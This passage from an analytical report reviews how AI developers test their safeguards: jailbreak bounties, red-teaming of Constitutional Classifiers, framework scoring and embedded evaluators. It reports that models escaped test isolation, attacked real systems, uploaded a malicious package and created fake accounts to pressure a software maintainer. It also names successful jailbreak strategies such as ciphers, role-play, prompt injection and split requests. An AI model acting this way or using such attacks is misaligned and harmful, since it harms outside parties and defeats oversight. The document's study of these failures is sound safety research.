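However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker could paste in documents or give the model a search tool. Removing the knowledge from the training data does not prevent this, and a test of what the model remembers would not cover it.

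Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported a smaller effect. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. The absolute change is only 2.9 points because the unfiltered model knew little, so the result is weaker evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

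### Carrying over an earlier result

Developers don't repeat every dangerous-capability test for every model. Anthropic, for instance, did not run the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had already decided to give the stronger safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, so skipping the trial could not result in weaker safeguards.

OpenAI carried over an earlier result in the less cautious direction. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two guard models that OpenAI made by further training its open-weight gpt-oss models. Because that training added no biological or cybersecurity data, OpenAI concluded that its earlier estimates of the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss also applied to the new models.

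This inference is reasonable. In the earlier work, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, so the estimates already allowed for a determined attacker. The original models also remain available to anyone, so the new ones increase the danger only if they give an attacker a better starting point.

The test results also provide some indirect support. On a general knowledge test in 14 languages, with the models set to reason at length, the larger model's average went from 81.3% to 80.9% after the extra training, and the smaller model's went from 75.7% to 76.8%. Neither change suggests that the models gained much new knowledge.

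But training can change abilities that its data don't cover. With the reasoning setting on low, the two models improved by four and five points on the same knowledge test. The smaller model's score for resisting one kind of prompt injection fell from 0.639 to 0.512, while the larger model became much better at keeping its instructions secret. OpenAI found that the new models tended to be worse than the originals at following the order of priority among instructions, and wrote that more research was needed to understand why.

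The inference seems reasonable for these two models, but the absence of biological data would be weak evidence if the extra training had been longer or had taught the models to plan and use tools. Rerunning the automated biology and cybersecurity tests would have been a fairly easy way to check the inference. But the tests would share any gaps in the original threat model, and any route that OpenAI's estimates for gpt-oss left out would also be missing from a document that relies on them.

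### Twelve companies and the risks they have not listed

A company could reduce its dependence on one threat model by looking for risks that aren't on its list. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI checked whether twelve companies had promised to do so. They scored the companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 10% on one it barely acknowledges.

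| What the researchers scored | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Identifying risks, both known and unknown | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Finding unknown risks | 0% | Not reported | 10% |

Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies described a process for finding a new category of risk. Nine monitored only two to four areas, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and most did not explain why they had chosen those areas over others. No company scored above 10% for feeding red teams' findings back into its risk models, so a red team that found an overlooked route might not have changed the next test.

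A company could improve on most of the weaknesses by copying a competitor. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. But no company has a good process for finding unknown risks, so the others have none to copy.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks rather than what they do. For example, Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but received no credit because its framework did not mention it. A company might therefore search for unknown risks without having promised to, and outsiders could not tell whether it had searched and found nothing or had never looked. The researchers also used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

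Even a careful test may miss a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result would be misleading even for a route that the threat model includes.

### When simulated targets turned out to be real

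Testers usually turn off a model's cybersecurity safeguards to find out what it can do. The safety of the test then depends on keeping the model away from real systems, which several tests in 2026 failed to do.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and it later disclosed a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment that left the models connected to the internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one partner built all four tests in which models reached the open internet.

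The testers relied on a single assumption, that the targets were simulated. They told the models this and used it to justify turning off the safeguards, since an attack on simulated targets could have hurt nobody. Because the assumption was false, the models had neither their usual safeguards nor accurate instructions, and the barrier that should have contained them was missing. More tests from the same partner could have repeated the fault, just as more prompts from one generator repeat the same patterns.

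The models could have served as a separate check, because they saw signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models discounted these signs and pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment.

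thezvi points out that Anthropic discovered the first incidents only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, which weakens Anthropic's argument that routine monitoring would catch a model behaving dangerously. A team has little reason to watch for real victims if it believes its targets are simulated.

A false belief about the targets does not explain every case. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, so correcting the model's belief about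 its target would not have been enough to prevent the behaviour. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

OpenAI's incident involved a different mistake about containment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Testers have to decide how strong the isolation should be before they have measured how well the model can break through it. If they underestimate the model, the test environment is likely to be too weak as well.

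### Why testers still need threat models

Testers can't examine everything a model might do, so they use a threat model to decide what to test. The planning trial took two days for each participant and needed specialists to grade the plans. Anthropic reserves such trials for cases where it is unclear whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Testing every imaginable route to every weapon would take far more time and specialist work, and no attacker could follow many of those routes.

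A score is also hard to interpret until someone connects it to a harm. Every Claude model in Anthropic's comparison, including those the company considered safe enough for baseline protections, beat human experts on the virology questions with images. The results could show that models were improving, but not which ones needed classifiers. In the planning trial, by contrast, Anthropic compared people who used a model with people who did not, and it had decided in advance how large a difference would matter.

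Without a threat model, developers also have trouble deciding how to respond to a bad result. If a test shows that a model knows as much virology as an expert, the developer could block all questions about viruses, but medical researchers and students ask most of them. A threat model identifies the information that would help an attacker most, so the developer can block that and leave most of the science available.

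Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how skilled attackers would be, that experts disagree about how much practical laboratory experience matters, and that its tests have to use safer tasks in place of the real ones. A tester with no threat model would face the same uncertainties and have a harder time telling which of them affected the result.

The drawback is that work without an obvious use can get less priority, even when it might reveal something new. Anthropic had planned to analyse past conversations to find jailbreaks that people were using, but by February 2026 it had deprioritised this because the results were not "actionable enough". That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it also meant less effort on a method that starts from what users do rather than what experts expect them to do.

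Publishing a threat model gives outsiders a chance to find what is missing. Stelling and colleagues praise xAI for setting out five steps in a scenario involving biological or chemical weapons, and Meta for listing a scenario for each catastrophe it wants to prevent. A specialist can object that such a list lacks a step or an entire route. But too much detail could help an attacker, so companies have good reason to share the most specific parts only with reviewers they trust.

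## One safeguard tested by its makers, bounty hunters and outside experts

The classifiers that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 belong to a family called Constitutional Classifiers. The company's researchers, bounty hunters, members of the public and government experts have all attacked some version of them, with very different results.

Most of these testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic focuses on such jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

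### From written rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a written list of topics to block and topics to allow. The list for chemical weapons blocks help with obtaining, producing and delivering certain chemicals, and with evading the controls on them. It allows topics such as the chemistry of cooking and the safe storage of household products.

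A language model with no safety training wrote questions about the topics and then answered them. Sharma and colleagues varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. They trained one classifier on prompts and another on responses. The response classifier checks each response as the chatbot writes it and can stop the chatbot partway through.

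A gap in the constitution would carry over into the training data, as it did when the hypothetical team left out wildlife trafficking. But once developers know about a gap, the method lets them fix it quickly by adding a rule and generating new examples.

### The makers' test

For their own test, Sharma and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with combinations of techniques. Some techniques came from published research and some from earlier attacks by Anthropic's staff. Others were text transformations such as ciphers. The researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model with no safety training. They then set aside for testing 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, including some designed to get past classifiers.

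Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked more than 95% of the held-out attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. This was a much harder test than a random split, but two members of the team built a single library of techniques for both the training data and the evaluations. Even the withheld techniques were therefore ones the makers had thought of or read about.

The held-out attacks were also new mainly to the classifier that reads prompts. A question disguised in an unfamiliar way can still lead to a familiar kind of answer, which may be one reason the response classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it also did better because some of the new attacks produced garbled answers that looked suspicious.

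They set the two classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible on "our jailbreaking dataset" while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. The paper doesn't say whether they excluded the 5,681 held-out attacks from this step. If they didn't, the 95% is probably a little too high, though choosing two numbers leaves little room to overfit thousands of attacks. Repeatedly testing on the same attacks during development could inflate the score more. The paper recommends building an evaluation set for "hill climbing" (repeatedly changing a system and keeping whatever raises the score), but it doesn't say whether they used the held-out attacks this way.

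The grading depended on the constitution too, because a language model wrote the rubrics with the constitution's harmful topics in its instructions. An answer that helped with a weapon in a way the constitution didn't list might therefore earn no points. But the grading also favoured the attacker in one way, since an answer could count as harmful if it covered about a quarter of the topics that an unguarded model usually covered.

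Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for the public, gives the attack success rate as 4.4% and the number of attacks as 10,000 instead of 5,681. With either total, at least 250 attacks succeeded. No single technique worked on all ten questions, which is more reassuring than the average success rate.

### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic had already run a bounty programme through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, mostly based on how a Claude model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the programme, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, although the estimate relies partly on self-reported time.

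The participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew the system's general design. For most of the programme, they could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed and try once more. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's typical answer.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, but none contained passing answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report had passing answers to five questions, and the best participant had passing answers to six across all their reports.

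However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence about a version that people would tolerate. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that refused about 1.7%. It resisted a sample of prompts from the bounty even better than the prototype had, but those were known attacks that nobody had tuned against the new version.

One report seemed to answer everything, but the cause was a software fault that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the fault just as well.

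Bounty hunters are also not fully independent of the developer. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, points out that people who want to report such jailbreaks to Anthropic or OpenAI must first be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades their work against a rubric they can't see, and they need its consent to publish. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and has tested versions of these classifiers.

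### Attacking the rubric

In the highest-scoring reports, participants mostly either reworded a harmful question until it looked harmless or got the chatbot to write a very long answer. Answers obtained either way could earn points by covering many of the rubric's technical terms. One prompt never named the dangerous substance, yet the answer covered 8 of the rubric's 12 topics, compared with an average of 9.2 for an unguarded model. After reading such answers, Sharma and colleagues judged many far less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

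Even on Claude without the classifiers, only about 14% of a sample of the bounty attacks succeeded, compared with 86% in the makers' own test. Sharma and colleagues think the rate was low because participants had often changed the question's meaning.

The rubric therefore probably made the safeguard look worse than it was, whereas a grader that misses the same harmful responses as a guard model makes the guard look better. But the rubric also weakens the bounty as evidence that the safeguard is strong. The programme paid for rubric points, so participants spent some of their hours on easy ways to earn them. Those hours are little guide to how the classifiers would hold up against someone who needed instructions that worked. And the safeguard's own makers decided that the high-scoring answers weren't very dangerous.

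### A week in public

In February 2025 Anthropic opened an online demonstration of the classifiers and invited anyone to try to get past them on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

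The demonstration took about as much total effort as the bounty, and the difference between no universal jailbreaks and one is small enough to be chance. The conditions also differed. Participants in the demonstration could check their answers with an automated grader as they worked, which a real attacker could not do. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Two days in, it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it paid out $55,000 in total.

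The most successful strategies used ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and harmless words in place of harmful ones. The makers' test had also included ciphers and reworded questions. A safeguard can therefore score well against the attacks of one class in a test and still fail against other attacks of the same class.

The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second try, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one question short.

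### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty counted only a universal jailbreak as success. He argued that a strategy that worked on some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in defence of their choice. Suppose that making a weapon takes N steps and that all of them must succeed. With an unguarded model, an attacker completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting one with half the detail, which lowers the probability of completing the step to 0.5. The chance of completing one step is then:

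0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). That is a roughly 36,000-fold reduction, and Sharma and colleagues report a median of about 100,000-fold. For five steps, though, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. The model supports their focus on universal jailbreaks when a process is long and difficult, but Willison's objection when it is short. It also assumes that an attacker can't recover from a failed step, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often could by asking again.

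The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks came up again in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted that the company still reported no universal jailbreak of Mythos.

### Government experts with inside knowledge

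The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers, some before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it. Others split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, exposing weaknesses that Anthropic called "blind spots". The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

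These outside testers knew far more about the safeguard than the bounty hunters did. Anthropic gave them models with no safeguards, details of the design, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content policies. They could also see the classifiers' scores, and they were in daily contact with the company at critical times. One red-teamer whom Ren and colleagues interviewed feared that inside knowledge would narrow a tester's search. Here it seems to have helped, though Anthropic doesn't report how many hours or attempts the work took.

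Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trace two classes of successful attack to the fact that the original design judged prompts and responses separately. In the first class, the attacker scatters a harmful request through harmless material. In the second, the chatbot disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen something like the second class and had trained the prompt classifier to block requests for such disguises, but attackers still got through.

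Jailbreaks of this kind can make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### Four versions compared

The redesign replaced the prompt and response classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with its prompt. A two-stage version reduces computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activity does the first check and also contributes to the final decision.

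Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on all four designs, with eight questions each time. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the number of vulnerabilities testers would have found at the first version's rate.

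| Version | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Expected at the first version's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 4.2 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 10.6 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.7 |

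Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the research, mentions only one universal jailbreak of that design. One attack on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight and took 100 hours to find. Nobody got answers to all eight from the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

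The rates fall by more than two-thirds from the first version to the last, but the counts are small. If every query had the same chance of revealing a vulnerability, and the final version were as weak as the first, testers would still find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. For the exchange classifier, the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 21%. The evidence of improvement is strongest for the cheaper version, where the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 5%.

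Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this lower-compute version, with substantial effort and automated tools. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the ICLR website presents what appears to be the same version as a "production-grade" system and cites more than 560,000 queries as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks. The claim is accurate for the attacks in the bounty, but the abstract does not mention the outside experts' jailbreaks.

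Other changes make the rates even harder to compare. The classifiers guarded a different chatbot in each of three bounties. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, but a chatbot that handles disguised requests better could give an attacker better answers. For the last two versions, they also raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and rubrics for practice. Those changes should have helped or motivated attackers. But the team also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on six.

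The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Participants in the earlier bounties needed credits to send queries, but those in the last two did not. If removing this requirement led people to send more queries for each serious idea, the rate would fall even if the safeguard were no stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. This separates training from testing better than a random split does. But they used the same test set to choose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers. This probably made little difference for the best pair, because equal weights did almost as well. They warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, and say that people need to keep attacking the system.

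### The part that independence played

The two-stage version offers the closest comparison between groups of testers, because bounty hunters and outside experts attacked the same design. The experts found universal jailbreaks after bounty hunters had made hundreds of thousands of queries without finding one that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. A long bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But the experts also differed from the bounty hunters in skill and tools, and perhaps in how long they spent, so their independence from Anthropic may explain little of their success.

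Results also changed when the kind of tester stayed the same. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the original prototype, but found four in a later bounty on a system of the same design. The later system refused far fewer harmless requests, the top prize was higher, and attackers had more time to learn from one another. Any of these could explain the difference.

Each new group of testers brought new ways to disguise a question, but the groups were hardly independent of Anthropic in what they tested for. Anthropic chose the questions and the grading method for its own test, the bounties and the public demonstration, and it gave the government experts its list of prohibited requests and its evaluation criteria. If the constitution omits a route to a weapon, the target questions probably omit it too, and a bounty hunter would earn nothing for finding it.

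## Ways to make test generation independent, and their limits

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing changes the examples, a bounty brings in new attack methods, and an additional grader can catch the original grader's mistakes. None of these adds harms that the developer's list leaves out. To add those harms, someone has to write another list, look at what people do with the product, or let outsiders decide what to test.

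### A second list and a second generator

In the software reliability research described earlier, separately written programs still failed together. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended that work to teams that aren't fully isolated. They call anything that affects both teams a "common influence", such as a shared set of test cases or a change of deadline. They proved that, for two teams that work in the same way, replacing a common influence with two separate ones of the same kind never makes joint failure more likely on average, and usually makes it less likely.

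A list of harms is a common influence on a safeguard and its test. Suppose that anyone who writes a list has a 50% chance of thinking of wildlife trafficking. If it is on the list, the builders and the testers each have a 10% chance of failing to deal with it. If it isn't, each has a 90% chance. With one shared list, the chance that both fail is:

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

When the two lists are written separately, each still omits wildlife trafficking half the time, but both omit it only 25% of the time. A second list therefore helps a good deal, even though the category is as hard to think of the second time as the first.

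*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tried to make a test independent of the training data for a guard model from the French company Mistral. The model answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence, so users can set a policy by writing a question. For the synthetic training data, the researchers drew up 73 narrow categories from 11 existing taxonomies. For the test, they designed a separate taxonomy of 52 narrow categories and generated examples with different language models and starting texts.

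The training and test lists divide harm differently. The training list has 15 categories for hate, while the test list has four. No narrow category in one list matches a single category in the other. But 10 of the test's 12 broad headings have a loose counterpart in training, and one team designed both lists. The test's three crime headings cover property, computers and drugs, so wildlife trafficking doesn't clearly belong under any of them. The test list also omits jailbreaks, and the researchers relied on outside benchmarks for those.

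Each question in the test comes with two kinds of harmful text, which the guard model has to tell apart. One shows the harm in question and the other shows a related harm, such as kidnapping instead of physical violence. This is a good test of whether the model can follow an unfamiliar policy, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody wrote a question about.

Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on this test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which Calvi and colleagues had no part in training, scored 94.1%. This suggests that their design of both lists gave Shieldstral no overwhelming advantage, although the OpenAI model is nearly seven times as large and reasons before it answers.

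The researchers also made a validation set from the test taxonomy, using the same language models that wrote the synthetic training data. Shieldstral scored 88.7% on it, lower than on the test set written by different models. If sharing a generator had inflated the score much, Shieldstral should have scored higher on the validation set, unless that set happened to be harder.

Their evidence on what the synthetic data added is weaker. A version trained only on public data scored 61.1% on the validation set, and adding the synthetic data raised this to 84.4%. Calvi and colleagues credit the gain to generalisation, because the two taxonomies were separate. But the same language models produced both the synthetic training data and the validation set by rewriting harmless texts into harmful ones, so the trained model may also have learned what such rewrites look like. The scale is also misleading,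 because about 62% of the validation examples called for a "yes", and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 77%. Testing the public-data version on the other test set would show how much of the gain remains when the generator changes.

The extra list took little work because the researchers wrote only 90 questions by hand, one for each category at each level, and language models did most of the rest. Hiring a different team to write the list would cost more, but it would remove the assumptions that one team brings to both lists.

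### Threats found in real traffic

A developer can also start from what people send to the product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this. An automated system monitors the live traffic behind Sangfor's guard model for threats that get through. When the company's blue team (its defenders) confirms a new threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples and the system retrains the guard model. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of the 15 new threats Sangfor had to add. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

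For six of the threats, the researchers built test sets from real traffic and added a few harmless examples to sets that had too few. The table gives F1 scores for Sangfor's guard model before and after the updates, and for a larger model from Alibaba.

| New threat | Sangfor's model before | Qwen3Guard-8B | Sangfor's model after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 93.4% | 96.2% |
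| False claims about which country owns a territory | 21.6% | 21.2% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 55.4% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 63.2% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 86.3% | 97.9% |
| Requests disguised as mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 77.6% | 97.0% |

The first two columns of scores are the best evidence for testing on real traffic. On six public benchmarks, Sangfor's original model scored between 77% and 94%, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored between 68% and 96%. A developer who saw only those results would have had no warning of a 21% score on territorial claims.

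The last column is less independent. The blue team defined each threat, and its definition guided the training examples. The system also kept working on each new version until its F1 on the new threat reached 95%. If it measured that F1 on these same test sets, the final scores are probably a little high. Ming and colleagues therefore added attacks reproduced from three published papers, one for each disguise. The model's scores on these attacks rose from 71–82% to 92–97%. The three new kinds of harm had no public benchmark, so their scores were not checked this way.

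Some threats never stand out in traffic. Sangfor learns of new kinds of harm mainly from its customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. To find harms that nobody has reported, the system converts each conversation into numbers that represent its meaning and compares it with the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

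A conversation with a similarity of 0.9 to each of its ten nearest neighbours has a novelty of 0.1. The system scores each training example's novelty against the other training examples, and keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of them. It then groups similar conversations and shows the blue team any group that reaches 30 conversations.

A request about smuggling parrots could fail to reach the blue team because it is close in meaning to ordinary questions about pets, or because it is too rare. If a harm appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, it would take about three million conversations to produce a group of 30, even if the system kept every example. Someone who wants help with a weapon may ask only once. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not detect a harm that builds up over a long conversation.

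The blue team also has to agree that a group is harmful. Sangfor's ten headings, which include damage to the country's reputation, follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where the product runs. Testers elsewhere would pick out different threats in the same traffic.

*AdaptiveGuard*, an earlier system that Ming and colleagues used for comparison, shows how a search for unusual inputs can fail unnoticed. It retrains a guard model when a detector finds unusual prompts. The detector never flagged either kind of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary, and the retrained model's F1 on territorial claims was only 18.8%. Customers can also miss a harm, as when many ChatGPT users gave good ratings to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

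### Members of the public

Outsiders may worry about harms that neither the developer nor its customers would mention. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public red-teaming exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024. The exercises were meant to answer the criticism that in-house red teams know too much about the system, favour the developer's categories of harm, and are too alike. The 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed fit the last criticism. All were between 20 and 35 and only two were women, though they were not a random sample.

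In the first exercise, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. For the second, the organisers picked participants from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a cybersecurity conference, where they attacked office software from four AI providers, looking for failures in six risk categories from a NIST framework. The third, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

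Participants brought their own prompts and their own sense of what would be offensive or dangerous where they live, but the organisers chose the scenarios and categories. A participant who found that the meal planner recommended an endangered species would have needed somewhere to report it. The second exercise came closest to providing that, because it also asked participants to judge how useful the framework was, which gave them a reason to mention failures that fitted none of the six categories.

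Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results and could work in many countries, and they report that the Singapore exercise supplied data for new benchmarks. But they don't report how many failures participants found or compare the results with those of an in-house red team working on the same models. It is plausible that outsiders find different harms, but testing this requires that comparison. A useful comparison would give both groups the same system and number of hours, then count the types of harm that only one group found.

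Public exercises are also poorly suited to the most dangerous subjects. A developer can ask hundreds of strangers to look for spoilers, but not to explore new routes to a biological weapon with an unguarded model. Some harms are also hard for anyone to find before release. Ren and colleagues report that subtle risks to vulnerable users often did not show up until people were using the product, and they recommend studying users throughout development.

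### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". How much they protect against it depends on the kind of independence they have. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, distinguishes three kinds. Technical independence means the people who check a system did not build it, and they form their own view of what could go wrong. Managerial independence means their organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report problems without the developer's approval. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget.

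In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

| Evaluator | Access | What it examines |
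|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Risks from the company's models and practices |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and monitoring records from one large training run | Misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed limits | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
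| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity | Problems that arise during training |

Access of this kind can reveal problems that no test of a finished model would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the models that, long before release, compromised Hugging Face's systems. It also points out that risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Anthropic had a gap of this sort when its contractors used its models for months without the biological classifiers.

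OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looks much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of organisations and the value of their projects.

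The two companies also differ in who decides what to look for. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants assessors to work to. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models subvert the controls on them. A narrow scope lets a small team study each question in depth, but an evaluator with a fixed set of questions is unlikely to come across a threat outside them.

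Of these projects, the one in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* deals most directly with shared blind spots, because Transluce will examine the tests themselves. It will assess how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and could find a kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI forgot to test for. The project does not cover missing kinds of misuse, such as help for wildlife traffickers.

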